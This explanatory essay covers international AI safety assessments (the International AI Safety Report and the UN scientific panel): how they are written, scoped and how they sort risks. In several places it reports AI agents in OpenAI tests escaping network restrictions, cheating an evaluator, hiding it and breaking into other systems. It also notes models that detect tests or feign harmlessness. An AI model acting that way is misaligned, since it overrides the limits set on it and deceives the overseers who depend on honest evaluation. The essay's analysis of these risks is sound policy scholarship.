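# Evidence-based reports on AI threats: how they sort misuse, malfunction and societal disruption, and inform policy without recommending measures

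## What these reports are and where they came from

An evidence-based report on AI threats is a scientific assessment, which gathers and weighs existing research for decision-makers and does no new experiments. The best-known assessments are the climate change reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has produced since 1990. Governments have wanted something similar for AI since 2023, and two series now exist. One is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The other comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. In both, experts describe what AI systems can do, what harm may result and how well people can manage that harm, but they leave governments to decide what to do about the findings.

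The distinction between weighing research and producing it is not always clear. For the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on new forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and on four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These are new material of a sort, though they did not come from experiments.

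### The basic terms

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report deal only with general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. Chatbots are general-purpose AI, and so are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight, for instance by creating files or acting on the web. Bengio and colleagues also count image generators, models that steer robots, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to many different tasks. A program that only plays chess is excluded because it is narrow AI.

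Developers train a general-purpose model on very large amounts of text, images or other data, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. Because nobody writes the rules the model works by, even its developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do and have to test it to find out. This is one reason an outside assessment is worth having, and it also makes the assessment difficult.

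Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but they do not prescribe a way of combining the two. The simplest way is to multiply them, so that a one in ten thousand chance of harm to a million people counts as much as certain harm to a hundred. A harm that has never happened can then deserve as much space in a report as one that happens daily. But multiplying requires an estimate of both, and for most AI risks there is little systematic data on how common or how severe the harm is.

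The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three kinds, according to how the harm comes about. Misuse, which Bengio's team calls "malicious use", is harm that someone causes on purpose with an AI system. For example, a fraudster might clone a daughter's voice and phone her parents to ask for money. People already use cloned voices for fraud and extortion, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an account of a Stanford University report on AI.

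Malfunction is harm caused by an AI system failing or acting in ways nobody intended. A chatbot malfunctions when it invents a fact or gives misleading advice that someone follows. An extreme case would be a system that escaped human control altogether.

Societal disruption is harm from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. It needs no villain and no fault in any machine. Take a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job as a programmer because companies now give beginners' work to AI. Infobae cites a measurement by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab: by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most open to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. (Research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours, so the example is less settled than it sounds.)

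Bengio's team uses the term "systemic risks" for societal disruption. The glossary of the 2026 report defines these as risks that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what AI can do. The term can confuse readers because it means nearly the opposite in the EU's AI Act, where a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

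The evidence dilemma arises because AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect and check. Governments that act early may entrench a measure that is ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may allow harm they could have prevented. Companies face the same problem when they have to decide whether to release a model without proof that it is dangerous or safe. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

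The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives its own version of the dilemma when introducing its *Preliminary Report*, warning that governments need scientific evidence but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This version mentions only the risk of waiting, which makes it an argument for acting now rather than a dilemma. Bengio and colleagues' formulation is better because it also includes the risk of acting too soon.

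The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. The term usually means that tests overstate what the system can do. Leading models pass licensing exams in law and medicine but have struggled to count the objects in a picture or use unfamiliar software. Tests can also understate a model's abilities. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. An assessor therefore cannot correct for the gap by lowering every test score slightly.

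### From Bletchley Park to the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning the most capable systems, and they agreed to support a scientific report. According to Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, his team published an interim report in May 2024 and presented it at the next summit, in Seoul. The first full report came in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The full report added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and showed more clearly than the interim report where evidence was missing.

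The first full report was partly out of date on the day it appeared. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. The model did much better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including the report's chair, Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front asking people to read the risk assessments with these results in mind.

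The team published shorter reports between the long ones because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, no single yearly report could keep up with the field. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. A second update, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in November.

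The second full International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. The Office of the Chair presented it, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), as material for that month's AI Impact Summit in India. More than 100 experts took part in the report, which runs to 220 pages. It contains no specific policy recommendations, as Transformer's interview with the chair, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), notes. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN panel.

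Readers can now compare the two editions on some topics. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person under ten minutes, and that a year later they could complete some that would take about half an hour. Readers can't make the same comparison for privacy, copyright, bias or the environment, because the second edition is narrower and leaves them out. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public announcement of a third edition or of a further update to the second.

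The UN panel has its own mandate, from the General Assembly resolution that established it on 26 August 2025, and 40 members from all regions of the world. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains of the findings, which range from the science of AI, the economy and security to human rights, culture and child safety. The panel covers opportunities as well as risks. Its scope is therefore much wider than that of Bengio's other report, and misuse, malfunction and societal disruption are not its main headings.

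In September 2026 the panel tried a faster format, the thematic brief, to assess a single incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is dated 21 September, so the assessment took about two months, which is very quick for this kind of work. To publish that quickly, the panel released the text as an "advance unedited version". In the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with comparable dangers, and presents these approaches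 as options without recommending any. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Each of the main reports came out in time for a diplomatic meeting in Seoul, Paris, India or Geneva. This timing makes sense because ministers are most likely to want a briefing just before they meet. It also means that the writers' deadline for collecting evidence depends more on the diplomatic calendar than on the state of the research.

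### Other reports on the same ground

Stanford University convenes a panel every five years for its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a longitudinal study. The third AI100 report, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, is dated 10 November 2026 and has 127 pages. It does advise societies to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision, Infobae reports. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a trends report on its own test results, which a scientific assessment can weigh against other evidence. National cyber agencies, such as those of Britain and Canada, issue threat assessments that cover AI among other subjects and rely partly on secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check.

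### How the 2026 report is laid out

The second International AI Safety Report has three chapters. The first explains how developers build general-purpose AI, what it can do and how its capabilities might change by 2030. The second covers eight risks, grouped into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The third covers risk management: the tests and safeguards that developers use, the special difficulties of open-weight models, and the capacity of societies to absorb harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The sections in each chapter describe what has changed since the last edition, where evidence is lacking and what makes the matter hard for policymakers, but they don't recommend measures.

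### The steps in making such a report

Teams that produce reports of this kind face much the same decisions, in roughly this order. Someone has to commission the report and settle who writes it and who approves it. The writers then set the scope, sort the threats, and gather evidence on misuse, malfunction and societal disruption, each of which needs rather different methods. They have to state how confident they are in each finding and decide how to keep the findings current after publication. They also have to word the findings so that they are policy-relevant, meaning that they bear on a decision policymakers face, without being policy-prescriptive, meaning that they tell policymakers which decision to take. It is debatable whether anyone can inform a government without steering it, and a government may not read the report at all.

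## Deciding who commissions, writes and approves the report

Whoever commissions a scientific assessment has to decide who writes it and whether governments may change the text before publication. A report is usually faster to appear and franker if governments have little say in it, but ministers will find it harder to dismiss findings that their own officials have agreed to. The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have each settled this differently.

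### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the first report, chose Bengio as chair and published the rules in February 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final decision on scope, writers and wording. A secretariat of officials helped recruit the writers, collected comments and coordinated edits. Each country that had attended the Bletchley summit could nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which was to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. If the panel's members could not agree, the chair decided. Members who still objected to the near-final text could have their objections printed in a footnote or appendix.

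Ireland's representative published a short dissent to the interim report, calling its general tone "excessively negative". Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) mention the dissent in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

The procedure for the 2026 edition was much the same. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. More than 30 countries and international bodies had nominees on the advisory panel, who gave only technical feedback and had no role in approving the report. Bengio and colleagues say the writers jointly had full discretion under the chair's leadership,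 whereas the 2024 rules gave the final decision to the chair alone. The chair still has "ultimate responsibility", so it is unclear how a disagreement between him and the writers over a finding would be settled.

The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, supply the secretariat. The Office of the Chair describes the British institute's role as operational support, but under the 2024 rules the secretariat was also to advise on who should write the report and how to make it suitable for policymakers. Officials with those tasks can influence a report without voting on it.

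This design is fast, and the interim report came out about three months after the rules. It also lets the writers publish findings that some governments would not welcome. The drawback is that no government is committed to the findings. A disclaimer at the front states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and a ministry that dislikes a finding can point to that. Pouget and colleagues also criticised the first round because Britain had set the procedures alone and most of the countries taking part were rich.

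### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appoints the authors but does not approve what they write. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the procedure. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. Members serve in a personal capacity and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

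The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members had full discretion over the content and reached a "broad consensus" that did not commit any of them to every point.

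How they reached it is less clear. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the General Assembly left the rules of procedure open because governments could not agree on them. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could give administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The co-chairs and vice-chairs were left to write the rules.

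When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*) found no such account in the panel's report and complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document. The complaint is fair, because a reader can't tell from the words "broad consensus" whether two of the forty members had doubts about a sentence or fifteen did.

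Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance because they compete for money and mandates. Oweke reports that member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with rapporteurs from several other agencies. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they answer to the panel on substance. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a clear separation between the panel and an office with its own policy mandate.

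Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, contribute money to the panel's work. The panel names them, as the General Assembly asked, but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the donors have captured the panel, but they suggest pooling the contributions so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular output.

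### The IPCC

The climate panel gives governments a much larger role. They help define the questions and review drafts of a long report, which scientists in working groups write mainly from peer-reviewed research. Representatives of the 195 member states then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They do not approve the long report this way, and the scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

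A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it in the next negotiation, and Pouget and colleagues credit this procedure with carrying findings directly into national and international policy. But a cycle takes five to seven years, so an AI report begun at the time of the Bletchley summit would appear between late 2028 and late 2030 and describe systems no longer in use. Governments can also bargain over the wording. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

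| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | A chair and some 30 writers | 40 members in a personal capacity | Scientists in working groups |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary line by line |
| Time | About a year | Three months for the first report, then yearly | Five to seven years |
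| What it buys | Speed and frankness | Speed and worldwide membership | Government ownership |
| What it costs | Weak government ownership, heavy reliance on the chair | Unsettled procedures, little visible dissent | Delay, pressure to soften findings |

Other designs fall in between. At IPBES, the UN-linked biodiversity body, governments also approve the summaries, but usually in less detail, and a cycle takes about three years. Governments send data and comments to the UN's committee on atomic radiation but do not approve its reports. The General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in a resolution, which gives them some authority. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

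Publishing before the text is final also saves time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups release preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly released an unedited brief on the OpenAI incident.

### What came of the Carnegie study

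Drawing on a workshop that Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024, Pouget, Dennis and 22 co-authors concluded that no single body could do the job. A report that a few scientists write quickly will lack political weight, but involving every government in the writing will make it slow, so they proposed producing one report of each kind.

The UN would produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and would involve governments closely, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write the second report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have no other role. It would build on the British-led report and move to a permanent host. The candidates were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, which brings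 together scientific bodies from around the world. None scored well on all four of competence, independence, robustness and global inclusiveness.

Two reports now exist, but the UN did not follow the study's advice about its own. It set up a yearly process led by scientists, in which governments have no say over the text. The study had warned against almost exactly this, because it might dilute the treatment of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The concern about dilution looks exaggerated, because the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because governments have voted on the panel's members but never on its findings.

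The independent report has survived and still appears yearly. None of the three candidates has taken it over, however, and the British institute that ran the secretariat for the first edition was still doing so, with Mila's help, for the second. The study had said that the British arrangement might have to continue until something else was ready. (Two of its authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, went on to join the writing group for the 2026 edition, so they are not outsiders to the design they recommended.)

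The study also recommended cooperation between the two reports, without tying them too closely together. It suggested a written agreement, joint events, observers and shared experts, but warned against holding one report back for the other or pressing the two groups to harmonise their findings. Cooperation so far seems largely informal. The UN has a nominee among Bengio's advisers, but neither group mentions a written agreement in its account of how it works. The lack of a formal link may not matter much, since the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, influenced the UN's work without one.

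### The American refusal

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report, which named the US Department of Commerce. It commented on earlier versions of the second report but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when the report came out in February 2026. The United States is not listed among the countries with nominees on the advisory panel. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about the decision.

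Disagreement with the findings is one possible reason, but a general retreat from international bodies seems more likely. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Nine days after the report appeared, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Only Paraguay voted with it, while 117 countries voted in favour. The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote the previous August. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, AP (2026) reported. Later that month the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the India summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

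Bengio replied that a wider consensus would be better but that the report did not depend on American support. He is right about producing the report, since no government has a veto over it and researchers at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Princeton were among the writers. If governments had had to approve the summary line by line, the same refusal might have delayed or changed it. The lack of American support is still a loss. The UN panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and the US government, which has the most direct power over the companies there, has not accepted the report as common ground.

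The Americans also objected that the UN had chosen its panel in a "non-transparent way". Secretary-General António Guterres said that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by his digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. His account does not explain why these 40 were preferred.

### Companies among the reviewers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. These firms sell the systems whose dangers the report describes, so they have an interest in what it says. The reason to consult them is that they know things about their models that nobody else knows, and can spot errors. Some 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the text, and the writers were free to reject any comment. But the report lists only the reviewers' names, without their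 comments or the writers' replies. Publishing both, which Tucker and colleagues recommend to the UN panel, would let readers judge how the reviewers influenced the text.

At the UN, the question also concerns authors. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments had broadly agreed to keep the panel independent of such firms. Ukraine raised a similar concern about ties to a state, abstaining from the appointment vote because it believed the Russian nominee had close links with Russian state institutions.

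Members of the UN panel have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and they must keep their declarations of interests up to date. The General Assembly did not require anyone to publish those declarations, and the preliminary report does not contain them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while a standing committee at the IPCC reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing declarations, together with rules on when a member must stand aside. That seems right for a panel whose authors include company employees, since outsiders cannot check a promise to be independent.

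### One scientist at the head of two reports

Bengio helps to lead both the UN panel and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the report. Tucker and colleagues say that the UN panel gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which mirrors the research agendas of some of its best-known members. They object that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics, but they do not doubt anyone's integrity.

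Pouget and colleagues argued for some overlap in 2024, listing shared experts as one way to pass technical knowledge between the two reports. They had shared advisers and staff in mind, however, and did not propose a shared chair. The UN panel does have safeguards against domination by one person, since its members elected Bengio, he co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, and 38 others have a say in the text. The charge of a one-sided agenda is probably overstated too, because the seven domains of the preliminary report extend well beyond catastrophic risk. Still, when both reports include a warning that people may lose control of AI systems, a government should count this as rather less than two independent opinions.

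## Setting the scope and sorting the threats

A report's writers have to decide which harms to cover and how to group them. The grouping matters because officials are likely to read the chapters whose headings match their own work, and a harm that fits no heading is easy to forget.

### The sorting rule

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* groups harms by cause, and its three headings are easiest to apply in order. If someone meant to do harm, the case is misuse, even if the system worked perfectly. If nobody meant harm but the system failed, it is malfunction, and any remaining harm is societal disruption.

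The 2026 edition places eight risks under the three headings:

- **Misuse:** AI-generated content and criminal activity (such as fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who never agreed to them); influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunction:** unreliability; loss of control.
- **Societal disruption:** effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

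Sorting by cause is practical because harms with similar causes often call for similar responses. Police can pursue a fraudster and engineers can make a chatbot more accurate, but neither will help a young programmer whose entry-level job has disappeared. But one new ability can add to risks under all three headings. In his note on OpenAI's o3 model in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio linked its test results to cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and the labour market. A minister who wants to know what a new model changes therefore has to read several chapters.

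### Accidents, misuse and structure

The three headings go back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the website Lawfare. In it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories focus attention only on the last step before the harm. For misuse, this means a malicious person's motives and access to the technology, and for accidents, an engineer's competence or caution. Yet in many situations the danger would be about the same even if that person had behaved better.

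Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway network before the First World War. Timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as they should and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this kind of risk structural and compared it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may deserve more attention than whatever triggered the slide.

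They meant structure as a way of looking at any event, including one that seems purely accidental. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its computer vision. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

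The International AI Safety Report turns these perspectives into separate headings and narrows the structural one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how AI changes society and also how society's incentives make AI more dangerous. The 2026 edition covers only the effects of wide deployment under systemic risks. Its summary of risk management mentions competitive pressure on developers as an obstacle, but the report does not list that pressure among its eight risks. A reader who turns straight to the risks could miss the kind of cause that lay behind the Uber crash.

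### Four other ways of sorting

Dafoe also worked on Google DeepMind's scheme, which keeps misuse and structural risks but splits malfunction in two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system did not know. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance. "Know" is meant very broadly here and includes biases that a model picked up in training and could not put into words.

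The split is useful because mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, works well against mistakes. But a misaligned system may pretend to be harmless in tests, so the developer has to monitor it and restrict its access, as a company would with an employee it did not trust.

DeepMind's scheme clearly shows what a developer can do but obscures much of what is beyond a developer's power. Shah and colleagues address only two of their four classes of risk. They set aside structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, and mistakes because they consider them much less likely to cause severe harm. Their definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent, which leaves no obvious place for a developer who builds a system in order to do harm. They acknowledge that the classes overlap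 and are not exhaustive.

The EU's code of practice serves a legal purpose. Companies that develop the most advanced models can follow its safety chapter voluntarily as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. Those that do must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI) names them:

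- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The list does not sort dangers by intention, since its entry on weapons includes accidents. Its advantage is that companies know exactly which dangers to look for. They have to identify any other risks themselves, and the code gives examples such as privacy, discrimination, the environment and public mental health.

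Early drafts listed risks to fundamental rights among the core risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The drafters moved them to the second category because people use general-purpose models in far more ways than the developer can know about. They thought companies that build products on a model should be responsible for such harm. This is a reasonable argument about who can act, but it means the four risks are partly a list of what developers can deal with, so the list is not a ranking of the gravest threats.

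In practice, the two meanings of "systemic" cover almost entirely different risks. All four of the EU's specified systemic risks would count as misuse or malfunction in the International AI Safety Report, and neither of that report's two systemic risks is among the EU's four.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects 1,725 potential risks from existing documents. It classifies 1,480 of them by the entity that causes the harm (a person or an AI system), intent (on purpose or not) and timing (before or after release). Another 136 descriptions, about 8% of the total, gave too little information to classify, so writers quite often name a risk without explaining how it would come about. This classification shows combinations that the headings of misuse, malfunction and societal disruption obscure, such as harm that an AI system causes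 on purpose. But the number of entries only shows how often people have written about a risk, and is weak evidence of how likely or serious it is.

The UN panel sorts by area of life. Its seven domains are:

1. the science of AI;
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
3. the economy;
4. security, systems and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
6. culture, individual autonomy and child safety;
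7. management, governance and reliability.

This suits ministries, because a child protection agency can find its pages at once and see benefits next to harms, but it makes causes harder to follow. The United Nations report covers deepfakes and other synthetic media under security because they make authentic material hard to recognise, under human rights because 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, and under child safety because people use the technology to make sexual images of children. Anyone drafting a law on deepfakes would have to gather the evidence from all three sections.

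The three headings still seem the best starting point for a report on threats, because they can cover a harm that nobody has thought of yet, which a fixed list of four dangers cannot. The UN panel also has to report on benefits, and "misuse" and "malfunction" would make no sense as headings for those.

### What the scope leaves out

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had sections on thirteen risks, under the same three headings. The 2026 edition acknowledges in a footnote that it no longer has sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. It also dropped two sections that the footnote doesn't mention, on the global divide in AI research and the market's dependence on a few companies. The only new section is on human autonomy.

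Besides avoiding overlap with the UN panel, the writers had a scientific reason for narrowing the scope. The evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, they argue, so careful analysis is most valuable there. They also point to the Bletchley declaration, which singled out risks at the frontier. (The same declaration recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.)

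The argument is sound, but the eight risks don't quite follow from it. The list includes harm from AI-generated media, although the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* counts this among the risks that now have robust evidence. Cloning a voice for fraud also hardly requires a frontier model. Bias in the most capable models seems to qualify at least as well.

The timing was also a problem, because Bengio's team left topics to a UN panel that first met a month after the 2026 edition came out. The panel's July report does cover bias, privacy and the environment, but its economic findings mention copyright only in a list of legal frameworks that may have to adapt. A ministry that wants an international assessment of AI and copyright from either group has little to use beyond the 2025 edition.

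Governments set the main limit on the UN panel's scope when the General Assembly restricted its work to "the non-military domain". The panel cites this mandate as its reason for leaving out military AI and lethal autonomous weapons. It concludes that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies is also outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain, but use by terrorists and other non-state actors remains within scope. The report lists such use as a gap in the evidence. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

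Under this limit, the panel may assess how a model's laboratory instructions could help a private group, but not how the same instructions could help a government's weapons programme. The limit may have made it easier for the General Assembly to create the panel without a vote, since few states would welcome outside scientists examining their weapons. The omission does not mean that state programmes are less dangerous.

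The International AI Safety Report does not fill the gap, because none of its eight sections is about military uses. Neither international report therefore has a section for what was the leading example of a structural risk in 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI might help a state track another's missiles and submarines so well that the other could no longer be sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a crisis, even a state with purely defensive aims might then escalate first.

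### The system-safety objection

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology had more basic objections to the 2025 edition. He works in system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in whole systems of machines, people and organisations. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) complained that the writers listed risks without discussing how complete the list was or how they had chosen it. The 2026 edition partly addresses this by stating a criterion (emerging risks) and mentioning "extensive consultation", but its introduction still does not explain why these eight risks met the criterion and others did not. Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about the UN panel.

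Dobbe also argued that the writers confused safety with reliability. A highly accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. The three headings already cover the facial recognition example, which is misuse. The forecast example is a better argument because it shows that policymakers can't judge the danger of a malfunction from an error rate alone. The danger also depends on where people use the system and who checks its output.

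His third objection is to the phrase "unintended harm". The 2025 edition introduced malfunctions as harm that can arise even when users mean no harm. Dobbe asked whose intentions matter. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a flaw that the developer already knows about, and he thought the wording could shift responsibility from companies to users.

He has a point, and it applies to the sorting rule as a whole. The rule sorts harms by whether anyone intended them, regardless of whether anyone should have prevented them. For this reason, one participant in the discussion below an online forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" need not excuse anybody, since people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents.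 That is true of aircraft, where investigators establish what the manufacturer knew. A report on AI would have to supply the same kind of information before readers could judge whether a malfunction was also negligence.

### Four cases

The table shows where four cases fall in three of the schemes.

| Case | International AI Safety Report | Google DeepMind | EU's four specified risks |
|---|---|---|---|
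| A fraudster clones a voice | Misuse | Misuse | None |
| A chatbot invents a court ruling | Malfunction | Mistake, or misalignment if the model "knew" | None |
| An agent breaks into a server to cheat on a test | Malfunction | Misalignment, or a mistake if the agent did not "know" | Loss of control, possibly cyber offence |
| A user becomes dependent on a companion app | Societal disruption | Structural risk | Probably none |

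The cloned voice that asks worried parents for money is the easiest case to classify. It is misuse, because someone intends the harm and the software works as designed. That makes it a matter for the police, prosecutors and anyone who can restrict access to cloning tools. It also counts as societal disruption only if such calls become so common that people stop trusting familiar voices on the telephone, which harms honest callers too. That loss of trust is a matter for telecoms and banking regulators, who can look at other ways to confirm who is calling.

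Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer a ruling that does not exist, and the lawyer cites it in court. This is malfunction, because the system fabricated information and nobody wanted it to. Under this label, the people to act are those who regulate the developer or write the rules on product liability. But the lawyer also failed to check the ruling. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, under human autonomy, so the case also fits under societal disruption. Under that label, the people to act are the courts and professional bodies that set standards for lawyers. Both labels are right, and a report that used only one would understate the responsibility of either the developer or the lawyer.

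In the third case, a company tests an agent's hacking skills, and the agent breaks into somebody else's server to find the answers, much as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Nobody told it to break in, so this is a malfunction, but it doesn't fit either of the two malfunction risks well. An agent that can break into a server is hardly unreliable in the usual sense. The International AI Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for situations with no clear way to regain control, and the company can probably still switch this agent off.

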